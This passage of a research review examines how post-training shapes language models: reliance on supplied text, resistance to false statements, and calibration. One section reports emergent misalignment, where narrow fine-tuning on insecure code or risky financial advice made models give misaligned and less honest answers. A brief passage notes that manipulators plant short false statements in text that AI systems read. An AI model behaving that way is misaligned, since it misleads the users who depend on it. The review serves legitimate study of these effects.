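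Small changes to word choice can also have wide effects. Hewitt and colleagues adjusted the base Llama model's probabilities at every step with three hand-written rules. The rules made the model more likely to stop as its answer grew longer, discouraged repetition, and raised or lowered the probabilities of 15 words. With these rules and without further training, the model won 24.4% of comparisons with the normally tuned one. Making "according to" less likely everywhere would be a similarly simple change, but the experiment doesn't show that SFT would cause it.

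### Can a narrow lesson change a model's character?

The most dramatic evidence that the effects of training can spread widely is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly on unrelated ones. Betley and colleagues first reported it in 2025, after training models to write insecure code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that these models gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on a broader set of 48 that Betley's team had fixed in advance. When the team presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared.

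One explanation is that the model treats its training data as evidence about the author. Someone who quietly writes insecure code may be malicious in other ways, but someone who writes it for a course probably isn't. Another explanation is that the weight changes that help with the narrow task happen to affect other behaviour.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* tested both explanations on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model already trained as an assistant. It identified a pattern of internal activity present before the harmful training. Suppressing the pattern during that training cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding it to the original model raised the rate to as much as 45.4%. Removing the pattern only from the weight updates made almost no difference, which counts against the second explanation.

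If models do infer an author, the effect of removing references depends on what kind of author an answer without them suggests. It could be an expert who needs no help, which fits the claim's description of complete authority. But it could also be a cookbook writer, a hurried friend or almost anyone else, so missing references are much weaker evidence of character than sabotaged code. The security-course result also suggests that any effect might be weaker if the request said that an editor had removed the references.

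Narrow training can make a model less honest as well as more obviously malicious. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice. The model's rate of misaligned answers rose from zero to 40.7%, and its score on an honesty test fell from 56.3% to 46.2%. But the effect doesn't reach everything a model says. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that it varied from question to question. The model's internal activity before the narrow training partly predicted where the effect would appear, so it seems to depend on the starting model as well as the training examples.

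The size of the effect is uncertain too. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), researchers have found it across many models and training methods, but the measured rate changes substantially depending on the judge or threshold used to score the same outputs. It is also impossible to tell from a single rate whether a model has become misaligned or generally less capable. Researchers still disagree about why the effect spreads so broadly.

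These experiments make it plausible that training on ordinary-looking answers could change how a model answers in general. But the experiments used harmful training content, often on models that were already assistants. The claim here is about the effect of what mostly harmless answers leave out, such as citations, early in post-training.

One rough comparison is evidence against the claim that self-contained answers discourage hedging. *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (2025) found that instruction-tuned models used far more phrases expressing how sure they were than base models did on the same questions. The comparison is rough because such phrases can express confidence as well as doubt, and because the tuned models' training changed much more than references. If self-contained answers do discourage hedging, something else in post-training may be strong enough to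 hide the effect.

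## Does instruction tuning make models rely less on the text they are given?

If training on self-contained answers teaches a model to depend on its own memory, the model should rely less on a text that a user supplies. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) came close to testing this in *Dancing in Chains*. They trained LLaMA-7B, a base model, to answer questions from supplied passages and to summarize news articles. They then tuned the best version on about 257,000 requests and answers from public instruction datasets, including databricks-dolly-15k and ShareGPT, a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT. They left out examples that originally came with a context, such as Dolly's summarizing tasks.

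The tuning made the model much better at open-ended requests, raising its score for following instructions, as judged by GPT-4, from 0.30 to 0.74. But on tasks that called for answers in full sentences, its faithfulness fell from 0.82 to 0.55. Faithfulness here means that the passage supports the answer. Unlike citation faithfulness, it doesn't require that the model used the passage. A separate program estimated it by checking whether sentences in the passage implied those in the answer.

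The prompts included an instruction to add nothing beyond the passages, so better instruction following should have raised the faithfulness score. The answers still overlapped with the reference answers almost as much as before, which suggests that the model kept the relevant content but added unsupported material. When the task was to copy a phrase from the passage, faithfulness fell only a little.

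Instruction datasets contain long answers, which have more room for unsupported statements. Wu and colleagues therefore separated answers no longer than the reference answer from those that exceeded it by more than 100 tokens. Faithfulness fell substantially in both groups, but more in the long answers, so length explains only part of the decline.

They also ran the experiment in reverse, starting with Vicuna-7B, a version of LLaMA-7B that its developers had tuned on ShareGPT. After further training on tasks with passages, its score for following instructions dropped by 37.9%. Changes in answer length again explained part of the drop. It was 36.8% in a random sample of requests, but 22.0% among requests where the length of the answer had barely changed.

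The reverse result suggests a more ordinary explanation than the model learning to be self-sufficient. Training on any new task can weaken a skill that the model learned just before. Wu and colleagues did not test a model tuned on the same instruction data with its context examples left in, so it isn't clear how much of the fall from 0.82 to 0.55 came from leaving those examples out.

Mixing the two kinds of data removed most of the trade-off. Vicuna scored 0.82 for faithfulness on full-sentence tasks and 0.49 for following instructions when trained on passages alone, and 0.80 and 0.75 when trained on the mixture. The team's remedy, RESET, starts with the mixed model and generates several answers to each request in a sample of the training data. Automatic judges score the answers, and the model trains again on the best one for each request. A version trained on only 2,000 of these selected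 answers scored 0.92 and 0.77. Similar judges chose the training answers and graded the final model, so some of the gain could come from learning to match the judges' preferences. But faithfulness also rose from 0.80 to 0.95 on a summarizing dataset that the model hadn't trained on.

### The same questions with and without documents

In *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*, Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) make the comparison missing from that experiment. They trained five sizes of Qwen3, an open model, on multiple-choice questions about law, health, economics and psychology. They trained one version of each model on the questions and answers alone, and another on the same questions and answers with eight relevant documents before each question. Each document was a single sentence written by Google's Gemini. They then tested the models on new questions in the same subjects with no documents,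 with documents that supported the right answer, and with documents that favoured a wrong one.

The table gives the percentage of right answers for the smallest model, which has 0.6 billion parameters (0.6B), and the largest, which has 14 billion (14B):

| Model and further training | No documents | Supporting documents | Misleading documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, none | 23.4 | 60.7 | 15.3 |
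| 0.6B, questions and answers only | 32.3 | 49.7 | 26.9 |
| 0.6B, with relevant documents | 23.2 | 73.8 | 8.9 |
| 14B, none | 63.5 | 85.4 | 36.9 |
| 14B, questions and answers only | 64.1 | 86.6 | 43.4 |
| 14B, with relevant documents | 58.4 | 89.8 | 28.5 |

The difference between the last two columns shows how much the documents influence a model. In the 0.6B model, training on questions and answers alone cut that difference from 45.4 points to 22.8. In the 14B model it shrank only from 48.5 to 43.2, and in the three sizes between them it shrank by 4.5 to 12.8 points. Training with relevant documents widened it to more than 60 points at every size.

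So training on answers without their source texts made these models rely less on supplied text. This result, which Uzunoglu and colleagues report in a table of full results, needs some caution because they ran their significance tests on other comparisons. The small model may also have relied less on documents because it learned a good deal about the subjects, but this doesn't explain the result for the 14B model, whose accuracy without documents hardly changed. The training answers were short exam answers that contained no references to a source, so the experiment shows the effect of removing the source text, not of removing mentions of it.

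The team trained another version with eight documents about an unrelated subject. It was about as easily swayed as the version trained with no documents. Putting text before the question evidently isn't enough to teach a model to use that text.

### Why reliance rises and then falls

Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024), in *Context-Parametric Inversion*, measured context reliance repeatedly during instruction tuning, not just before and after it. They wrote prompts whose text contradicts the model's memory. One set used altered biographies of 500 real people, another used passages about world events that never happened, and a third required a wrong ending to a famous saying, such as finishing "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy".

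They tuned Llama2-7B on TULU, a general-purpose instruction dataset. On the invented world events, the model's context reliance rose from 40% to almost 90% early in tuning, then gradually declined. On the sayings, it rose from 40% to 70% before declining. Overall, reliance rose from 30% to 60%, then fell to about 35%. They found the same rise and fall in Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B, and with the Alpaca and UltraChat instruction datasets.

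Ordinary overfitting doesn't explain the fall in reliance on the text. On the sayings, reliance peaked well before the model finished its first pass through the training data, while scores on standard tests of mathematics, knowledge, reasoning and reading kept improving long afterward. Telling the model in the prompt to favor the text over its own knowledge didn't prevent the fall.

The finished model is best compared with the same model partway through training. Its 35% is slightly above the base model's result, so comparing only those two would suggest that tuning changed little. Some of the early rise may also come from the model learning to answer questions in the required format rather than relying more on the text.

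Goyal and colleagues tried to remove possible causes one at a time, using Llama2-7B and Alpaca:

- **New facts.** The model might have memorized facts during tuning that contradicted the test passages. The team removed the 5% of examples that mentioned countries or capitals and tested the model on passages with false capitals. Reliance still fell.
- **Too few texts.** Most Alpaca examples have no context, so the team kept only the 30% or so that do. Reliance still fell. It also fell in a model trained on SQuAD, a reading test in which every passage contains the answer word for word.
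- **Texts that the model didn't need.** The team removed the quarter of examples whose answers the model could predict most easily without the context. Reliance barely fell. The same filter applied to SQuAD prevented the fall there too.

These results complicate the claim about self-contained answers. If a lack of source texts had caused the fall, a dataset that included one in every example should have prevented it. The fall depended on whether the model needed the text to produce the answer. For example, a model can ignore an overview of Lionel Messi's career when asked which country he plays for, but it needs the table of scores when asked to rank the players in it.

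Some context becomes unnecessary partway through an answer. If a request asks for the top scorers from a named country, the model needs the country's name to predict the first player. During training, it sees the first player's name before predicting the second, and that name is enough to identify the country.

Goyal and colleagues explain the rise and fall by which examples change the model's weights most at each stage. An example changes them more when the model gives the target answer a low probability. At the start of tuning, those are mostly examples that the model can't answer from memory. Training on them shifts the model's attention toward the text, so the text contributes more to its predictions and reliance rises. Once the model has learned to read the answer from the text, these examples change the weights little. More of the remaining error then comes from examples that the model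 could answer from either the text or memory. Using memory more reduces that error further, so reliance on the text falls.

To express this mathematically, let *P*(*c*) be the probability of the answer in the text and *P*(*a*) that of the answer in memory. When the two conflict, the text's share of the probability is

*M* = *P*(*c*) / (*P*(*c*) + *P*(*a*))

The team proved that in a much simplified one-layer model, *M* is higher after one training step than before training or after two steps. The proof assumes that at least half of the examples need their text. It doesn't establish that the same happens in a full-sized model, although attention to the text in Llama2-7B did rise and then fall during tuning on Alpaca.

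The simplified model also covers training examples with no context, where the model recalls a fact it already knows. Adding such an example strengthens the initial push towards memory and leaves the push towards the text unchanged. Many self-contained answers are of this kind, so they should make the problem worse, but the experiments show that it can arise without them. Restoring the source text to a training example will probably help little if the model already knew everything in it. For the espresso thread, the manual for an obscure machine would be much more useful than an encyclopedia article on limescale.

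The remedies had mixed results. Filtering out examples that don't need their text worked best, but it lowered scores on the standard tests and is hard to apply to the many datasets that don't separate the text from the request. Goyal and colleagues also added passages with false facts to Alpaca, equal to 10% of its size, and trained the model to follow them. This helped with the altered biographies, which resembled the new passages, but not with the sayings. Accuracy on SQuAD dropped from 76% to 62%. They suggest that the new examples discouraged the model from giving true answers, which SQuAD's passages support. In TULU, where the added passages made up only 1% of the data, they had little effect.

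The team also tried training only the weights that determine where attention goes, so that the model would memorize fewer facts. This made the model rely more on the context for the invented world events, but not for the biographies or sayings, and it could lower scores on the standard tests.

### What the chat template changes

A model can also fail to use a text because it overlooks the relevant part. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *On the loss of context-awareness in general instruction fine-tuning*, tested this by hiding a sentence about eating a sandwich in Dolores Park within a long, unrelated text and asking a question that the sentence answered. The model had to find the sentence but didn't have to choose between it and a conflicting fact.

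One study compared the base and official instruction-tuned versions of eight open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. Each test hid a sentence in a longer text and measured the share of its keywords that appeared in the model's answer. Scores were averaged over 400 tests that varied the text's length and the sentence's position. Six of the eight tuned models scored lower than their base versions when the prompt used the chat template. The largest drop was from 100% to 84.7%, and the other five models lost between 0.4 and 7.4 points.

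When Wang and colleagues removed the template, that worst model's score recovered to 99.3%. They concluded that the tuned models could still find information. The models used this ability less when the markers identified the text as the user's. This fits a habit learned from training conversations better than a loss of skill.

Wang and colleagues also measured attention in one layer of each model. Adding the template reduced attention to the user's text and increased attention to the assistant's words. They then forced Llama-2-13B-Chat to attend more to the user's text, which raised its score from 92.1% to 93.8%, still below the 95.8% it scored without the template. The intervention also slightly lowered its accuracy on reading questions that required arithmetic. The shift in attention therefore seems to explain only part of the drop in score.

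In the final version of the paper, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) traced the habit to training answers that draw very little on what the user wrote. To find the answers that do, they measured how much attention a tuned model gave to the user's messages while processing each answer. With a cut-off of 0.6, where 1 would mean all of the attention, only 10% of answers in ShareGPT counted as dependent on the context. The figures for two other popular datasets, UltraChat-200K and WizardLM-70K, were 18% and 23%. These percentages are rough, because lowering the cut-off to 0.5 raises WizardLM's share to 34%, and because the measure counts attention to the question as well as to any accompanying document.

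Their remedy was to keep every example and, before training, add a special marker to the user's message wherever the answer depended on the context. At test time, they added the marker to every prompt. Accuracy on SQuAD rose in all nine combinations of three base models and three datasets, by 0.2 to 2.9 points.

The largest gain was on the hidden-sentence test, where Llama-2-7B tuned on ShareGPT went from 34% to 70%. Its rating for general helpfulness fell from 6.5 to 5.7 out of 10, but across the nine combinations that rating rose in six and fell in three. Marking the examples seems to let a model learn to treat questions that depend on a text differently from questions that don't. But a user or product developer has to decide when to add the marker.

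### A bare sentence and a coherent passage

When the supplied text is false, the result depends heavily on how it is written. Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026), in *Rewired or Gated?*, gave base models and their officially tuned versions the same false facts in two forms. The bare form was a single sentence, such as "Lionel Messi plays the sport of basketball." The coherent form was a short passage with supporting details, such as Messi's career in the NBA. The model then had to complete a sentence about the sport Messi plays. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer:

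| Model | Bare sentence, base | Bare sentence, tuned | Coherent passage, base | Coherent passage, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 67.5% | 26.3% | 98.3% | 95.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 64.5% | 22.0% | 100% | 87.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 87.0% | 36.9% | 99.7% | 99.2% |

The tuned models were far less likely to accept a bare false statement, but a few sentences of invented detail almost eliminated the difference. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) reports similar results for single passages that contradict what a model learned in training. Four of its five models followed the passage at least 94% of the time, even when they were highly confident in the original fact. It also notes that some older tests changed only a name in the passage, so the text no longer made sense and models had a reason to reject it.

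Pandere and colleagues also studied the models' attention heads, small components that pass information from one token to another. Some heads steer the model towards the answer in the text, and others towards the one in memory. When the team suppressed the five heads that most favoured the text, the rate at which the base models accepted the bare false sentences fell by 83 percentage points for Gemma, 41 for Qwen and 31 for Llama. Suppressing random heads from the same part of the model had almost no effect. Largely the same heads mattered before and after tuning, but tuning changed how strongly they acted. As in the hidden-sentence test, the mechanism for using a text remained, but tuning changed how much the model relied on the text.

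Pandere and colleagues didn't use a chat template, so the template can't explain why these models resisted false sentences, although it accounted for most of the missed sentences in the earlier test. Overlooking a statement and resisting it appear to be different problems. The evidence on resistance is narrow because all three models were small, every answer was a single token, and most questions were about which sport an athlete plays.

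Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, found the same pattern in somewhat larger models. They asked simple factual questions, such as which country Tokyo is in, after a false statement like "Tokyo is part of France." The false statements cut base Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 79.4% to 22.4%, but the tuned version's accuracy fell only from 79.2% to 55.3%. The tuned versions of Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B also lost less accuracy than their base versions.

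They then tried true statements about something else, such as "Paris is part of France." Base Llama's accuracy fell to 44.7%, while the tuned version's was still 73.0%. A model that places Tokyo in France after reading about Paris is repeating nearby words rather than deferring to a source. Some of the context-following in base models is probably this kind of repetition, so a drop after tuning can overstate how much deference the model has lost.

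It is also hard to attribute these drops to self-contained answers in particular. Pandere and colleagues, like Liu and Chu, used tuned models that companies had released, so preference training could have led those models to give less weight to a bare assertion just as easily as SFT could.

### When less deference is right

Whether a model should follow a text depends on how reliable the text is. If a user pastes in an espresso machine's manual that says not to use vinegar, the model should follow it, because the manufacturer is the better authority on the machine's seals. If the user pastes in an unsigned line saying that vinegar is safe in every machine, the model has little reason to change its answer. Pandere and colleagues think a model is right to reject a short, unsupported falsehood, and note that people who try to manipulate AI systems often plant short false statements in the text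 those systems read.

The same scepticism can make a model ignore a short, true statement. For example, a search system might retrieve one line saying that a company has a new chief executive, which the model can't already know if the change came after its training. Pandere and colleagues suggest giving the model more detailed evidence in such cases, but someone trying to deceive the model can do that too. One of the team's false passages describes Tokyo as the capital of Russia and cites the Russian government's official website. The notes that Kumar and Chopra credited to a "verified source" worked in a similar way. These models need a better way to tell good evidence from bad, which a general increase or decrease in deference won't provide.

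But some of the lost reliance is not healthy scepticism. A user who asks for a saying that ends in "heavy" isn't making a false claim, so a model that writes "fonder" has failed to do what the user asked. The sentence about Dolores Park contained nothing to distrust either. Wu and colleagues had told their model to stick to the passages, so its additions were mistakes even when they were true.

Too much deference can also make models less accurate, as the experiment with Qwen3 shows. When the test documents were misleading, the 14B model trained with relevant documents was right 28.5% of the time, compared with 43.4% for the version trained on questions and answers alone. The model trained with documents also did worse when it was given none, at 58.4% compared with 64.1%.

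Uzunoglu and colleagues think this happens because a model can reduce its training error by reading the answer in the document instead of storing it in its weights. To check whether the change in prompt format was responsible, they put eight irrelevant documents in front of each test question, so that the prompt had the same form as in training. Accuracy stayed within half a point of what it had been without documents, so the format wasn't the problem. At all five sizes, the models trained with relevant documents did slightly worse without documents than they had before any of this training, so besides failing to store new information, they must also have lost some of their ability to answer from memory.

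Training on a mixture of documents partly solved the problem. When half of the training documents were relevant and half came from another subject, the 14B model scored 89.8% with supporting documents, matching the version trained only on relevant documents, and its accuracy with no documents recovered to 62.3%. Its accuracy with misleading documents improved only to 30.2%. None of these models had trained on misleading documents, so they had no examples of when to reject a relevant document.

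Which weights the team trained also mattered. In the three smallest models, training only the attention weights gave higher accuracy with supporting documents than training only the feed-forward layers, which researchers associate with stored facts. With misleading documents, attention-only training gave accuracy 5.9 to 12.0 points lower than feed-forward-only training. A developer can use this choice to make a model defer more or less to documents, but not to make it defer only to reliable ones.

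Adding even an irrelevant text to a question can make a model get it wrong when it would otherwise have answered correctly. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* describes an experiment by Cheng and colleagues (2024) on questions that six models had answered correctly without any context. When the researchers added a context, the models changed their answers in more than 60% of cases, whether or not the context was relevant. For example, a model that had correctly named the director of *The Dark Knight* could fail to do so after being given a passage on medieval poetry.

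### Larger models

These experiments used open models, most of them small by current standards. Wu and colleagues and Goyal and colleagues used models of about 7 billion parameters, and Pandere and colleagues used models of 3 to 4 billion. The largest tuned model that any team compared with its base version had 27 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues left out stronger commercial models because their developers don't release the base versions needed for the comparison.

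Liu and Chu tested models of up to 72 billion parameters, but they compared sizes, not base and tuned versions. Larger models were generally less likely to repeat a sentence from the prompt, but slightly more likely to repeat a false statement. As model size increased, the context also had more influence on responses that weren't copied from it. Size alone therefore doesn't seem to make a model less dependent on its context.

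Training on questions and answers alone had less effect on larger models. It reduced the documents' influence by 22.6 points in the 0.6B version of Qwen3, but by only about 5 points in the 8B and 14B versions. If the effect is equally small or smaller in the much larger models behind today's leading assistants, users might not notice it. But results from five sizes of one model family, trained on exam questions, are too little evidence to tell whether it is that small.

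## Which stage of training makes models sound surer than they are?

A model's confidence appears both in the probabilities it gives its possible answers and in the wording of its reply. Training can change one without the other. *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) describes a model that gives each of 50 trivia answers a probability of 70% and gets 35 of them right. The probabilities match its accuracy, but every reply reads "The answer is X", so someone who believes all of them will be wrong 30% of the time.

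Chat users see only the wording of an answer. Researchers more often study the probabilities the model assigns to its answers, which are easier to score, or ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. That percentage can differ from both the assigned probability and how sure an ordinary reply sounds.

### How to measure calibration

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort a model's answers into groups by confidence, usually ten, and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. They then average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

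ECE = Σ (*n*ₖ / *N*) × |*a*ₖ − *c*ₖ|

Here group *k* contains *n*ₖ of the *N* answers, with accuracy *a*ₖ and average confidence *c*ₖ.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 40 answers a confidence of 95%, but only 30 of those (75%) are right, a gap of 20 points. It gives the other 60 a confidence of 55%, and 39 (65%) are right, a gap of 10 points. The calibration error is 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 10 = 14 points. The model's average confidence is 71% and its overall accuracy is 69%, so comparing only the averages would hide both errors.

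A model can have a low calibration error even if few of its answers are correct. For example, a model that guesses among four options and gives each a probability of 25% has an error of about zero. A high error could mean that the model was either too sure or not sure enough.

### Before and after post-training

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared the base and official tuned versions of six open models. They used MMLU, a test with multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, and ran the tuned models with and without the chat template. The table gives the calibration error of the models' probabilities, in percentage points:

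| Model | Base | Tuned, no template | Tuned, with template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.6 | 11.8 | 16.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.7 | 8.0 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 4.3 | 24.0 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | 4.0 | 11.3 | 13.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6.2 | 38.4 | 42.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.3 | 22.3 | 24.5 |

On average, tuning raised calibration error by 13.1 points and the template added another 2.7. Accuracy also rose, by 3.7 points with tuning and 1.1 with the template. The effects varied widely between model families. In the two Llama models, the template did about as much harm as the tuning. In every family, tuning harmed the larger model's calibration less than the smaller one's.

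A difference in prompts can't explain the 13.1 points, because the base models and the tuned models without the template received the same prompt. But "tuned" covers everything the developers did after pretraining, so the comparison can't separate SFT from preference training.

A model that becomes surer can also become better calibrated. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026) tested three pairs of base and tuned models on three multiple-choice tests. The calibration error of the models' probabilities rose in all nine combinations. The confidence the models stated when asked also rose in all nine, but its calibration error fell in six. On a test of grade-school science, Llama-3.1-8B answered 82.2% of questions correctly both before and after tuning, while its average stated confidence rose from 49.2% to 90.4%. The base model was so underconfident that this rise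 cut the calibration error from 33.0 points to 8.5.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also asked models to state their confidence, and found that tuning made it less accurate. The results may differ because Proskurina and colleagues asked only about the option the model had chosen, whereas Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked about each of the four options, three of which were wrong. A model that gives 90% confidence for any answer it is shown will look well calibrated if researchers ask only about its own choices and those are usually right, but badly calibrated if they also ask about the wrong options.

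The prompt matters just as much for probabilities. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took answers from five tuned models and measured how probable each answer was after different prompts. The average was 15% after the bare question and 73% after the prompt that had originally produced the answer, which asked for a best guess and a probability. The models looked too unsure after the bare question in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, and too sure after the original prompt in all 20. Calibration error therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model, so figures from different papers aren't directly comparable.

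### Does a model trust an answer because it is its own?

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues wanted to know why the chat template makes calibration worse. They showed tuned models a four-option question with one option given as the answer, and asked how confident the models were in it. They either put the answer in the assistant's turn and called it "your answer", or put it in the user's message and called it "the answer".

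The models were more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own. The average difference was 15.8 points when the team measured the probability that the model would call the answer true, 18.1 points when it asked the model for a percentage, and 26.8 points when the model chose from a scale from "very low" to "very high". For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the differences were 7.6, 11.2 and 22.2 points.

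The team calls this an ownership bias and suggests that a model implicitly trusts whatever it seems to have written. However, the researchers had inserted every option into the assistant's turn themselves, including options the model would never have chosen. The same options also appeared in the user's message, so the difference can't come from models agreeing with answers they would have given anyway.

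Kim and Kang did find such a preference, but it was much smaller. They put all the answers in the assistant's turn without telling the model who had written them. When a model had answered a question wrongly, its confidence in that answer was 4.4 points higher than its confidence in another model's wrong answer. That leaves most of the gap to be explained by the answer's position, the word "your", or both.

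The models might also be discounting what users write, rather than favouring their own answers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues point out that a model that flattered users would have been more confident in the user's answer. The result counts against flattery, but it doesn't show whether the models were more confident in an answer because it came from the assistant or less confident because it came from the user. Testing that would require a neutral condition, such as an answer from a third person, which the experiment didn't include.

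The tuned models' results without a template are the nearest thing to one, since the prompt then has no user or assistant. The team's averages for calibration error, again in points, are:

| How the team measured confidence | Answer shown as the model's | No template | Answer shown as the user's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "true" | 28.8 | 27.2 | 19.0 |
| Percentage | 60.8 | 54.9 | 42.9 |
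| Scale of phrases | 50.1 | 45.3 | 24.0 |

The results without a template are much closer to those for the model's own answers than to those for answers in the user's message. This suggests that putting an answer in the user's message lowers the model's confidence more than putting it in the assistant's turn raises it. The comparison is rough, though, because tuned models are rarely trained on text without a template during post-training and may behave oddly without one.

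If models discount options that appear as the user's, the discount removes only some of their excess confidence. The four options exclude one another, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. The average total was between 135% and 243% when the options appeared as the user's, depending on how the team asked, and between 198% and 315% when they appeared as the model's own.

A discount would also fit the finding that tuned models are less likely than base models to accept a bare false sentence in the prompt. SFT could plausibly cause the discount, because it usually trains the model only on the assistant's text. But Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested finished models, so preference training could just as well be the cause.

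### Following the probabilities through training

Dolly allows a cleaner test of SFT because it has had no preference training. Databricks made it by training Pythia, an open base model, on databricks-dolly-15k. Lithgow-Serrano, Kanjirangat and Antonucci (2025), in *Causal Understanding by LLMs*, gave both models sentences from medical abstracts and asked whether each one described a direct cause, a conditional cause, a correlation or none of these. Calibration error rose from 13 points in Pythia to 36 in Dolly for the 7B models, and from 15 to 56 for the 12B models.

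SFT alone can therefore make a model much too sure, even without raters who prefer confident answers. But this is a single task, and all four models scored between 21% and 25% on it, no better than the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Pythia had spread its probability almost evenly over the options, so its low confidence happened to match its low accuracy. Any training that led it to favour one option, without teaching it to choose better, would have raised its calibration error.

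In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B after each stage of the Tülu 3 training recipe, using copies released by the recipe's developers. They asked every copy the same 22,267 short factual questions and counted the answers that were nearly certain, meaning that their tokens had an average probability of at least 95%.

| Stage | Nearly certain and right | Nearly certain and wrong | Share of nearly certain answers that were wrong |
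|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 6.5% | 0.28% | 4% |
| After SFT | 13.3% | 1.16% | 8% |
| After DPO | 21.3% | 2.79% | 12% |
| After reinforcement learning | 24.6% | 3.83% | 13% |

The last column, calculated from the other two, is the most useful for judging calibration. If a model is at least 95% sure of a set of answers, no more than about 5% of them should be wrong. The base model met that standard and the later versions didn't. The share of these answers that were wrong rose nine points, about four from SFT and the rest from later stages. Preference training, here DPO, added the most nearly certain errors.

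The paper gives three different counts of the errors the base model made with near certainty. Its comparison of stages gives 63, but it gives 38 elsewhere, and a breakdown by dataset adds up to 23. The rise to 852 errors at the end of training is far larger than these discrepancies, but the figures are too inconsistent to support a claim that some stage multiplied errors by exactly four.

The team also followed a version of Mistral-7B, where the results were less consistent. Errors made with near certainty fell from 186 in the base model to 13 after SFT, then jumped to 655 after DPO. Huang and colleagues attribute the fall to longer answers. After SFT, the model replied in sentences, and its uncertainty about ordinary words such as "official" lowered the average probability. They point out that the model had become surer of its first token. But many sentences begin with "The", so certainty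 about the first token doesn't show certainty about the fact.

The chat template contributed here too, as in the MMLU experiment. Huang and colleagues conclude that changes in the weights explain most of the rise in nearly certain errors, because tuned models still made at least four times as many as base models without the template. Their counts support a less definite conclusion. For Llama-3-8B, the base model made 18 such errors, and the tuned model made 637 with the template and 108 without it, so removing the template eliminated about 85% of the increase. The figure was 66% for Qwen3-8B and 49% for Mistral-7B.

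Preference training inherently tends to push probabilities too far. For a pair of answers, DPO minimizes −log σ(*β*Δ), where σ is a function that rises from 0 to 1 and *β* is a fixed positive number. Δ measures how much more training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer than that of the rejected one. The loss keeps falling as Δ grows, however large Δ already is, and it doesn't depend on whether the preferred answer is true. When Huang and colleagues extended DPO on Mistral-7B from one pass through the data to eight, errors made with near certainty rose from 1,630 to 2,409 and accuracy fell from 47.6% to 43.8%.

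SFT has no tendency to make models overconfident when its examples resemble the questions the model will later face, because it rewards matching the frequencies in the data. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compares versions of Qwen3-4B-Instruct trained on identical data with SFT, reinforcement learning and DPO. The SFT version had a calibration error of 3.4 points, compared with 13.5 for the reinforcement learning version. Qwen's developers had already used reinforcement learning on the starting model, so here SFT repaired the calibration of a model that had been through a stage that usually comes after SFT.

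The training data covered all seven test tasks and included practice in judging answers, which helps explain the good result. By contrast, Dolly and the Tülu 3 model were trained on general requests and then tested on a different kind of question. SFT can evidently improve or harm calibration, depending on what the examples teach and which tasks researchers use to test it.

Confidence is harder to assess in models that reason at length before answering, because it changes as they reason. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, trained copies of one Qwen model on the same mathematics problems, using either reinforcement learning or SFT on another model's reasoning. They first checked whether confidence before any reasoning predicted which problems a model would solve. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the SFT model scored 0.53 and the reinforcement-learning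 model 0.32. The reinforcement-learning model therefore tended to be more confident about the problems it would fail than about those it would solve.

When confidence was measured after the reasoning, the order reversed, and the reinforcement-learning model's confidence was the more useful. Li and colleagues had each model solve every problem many times and took a majority vote. Limiting the vote to the most confident tenth of attempts raised the reinforcement-learning model's accuracy from 57.4% to 62.8%, but lowered the SFT model's from 59.8% to 54.4%.

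### When the wording turns confident

A model's probabilities don't determine how sure its answers sound to a reader. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) studied the wording of answers from models available in 2023. They sorted phrases into expressions of certainty, such as "I'm 100% certain", and hedges, such as "I'm not sure, maybe". They counted answers with neither as plain statements.

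To find which stage of training introduced confident wording, researchers compared three OpenAI models from the GPT-3 family: a base model, one with SFT and one with RLHF. The prompts asked for a multiple-choice answer and, in most cases, for some expression of certainty or doubt. The base and SFT models hedged more often than they expressed certainty, while the RLHF model did the reverse. Llama 2 showed the same reversal between its base and RLHF versions, although that comparison can't separate the effect of RLHF from that of the SFT that came before it.

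The reward for plain statements supports the same conclusion. Zhou and colleagues used a public reward model to score replies to questions about capital cities, varying how the replies opened. Plain statements averaged 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. A model trained to earn this reward would learn to drop both emphatic and hedging phrases. If a prompt required one or the other, an emphatic phrase would lower its reward less.

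Zhou and colleagues tested nine finished models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. When the prompt didn't ask for a confidence level, at most 5% of answers expressed certainty or doubt. When it did, most models expressed certainty more often than they hedged, and 47% of the answers that expressed certainty were wrong.

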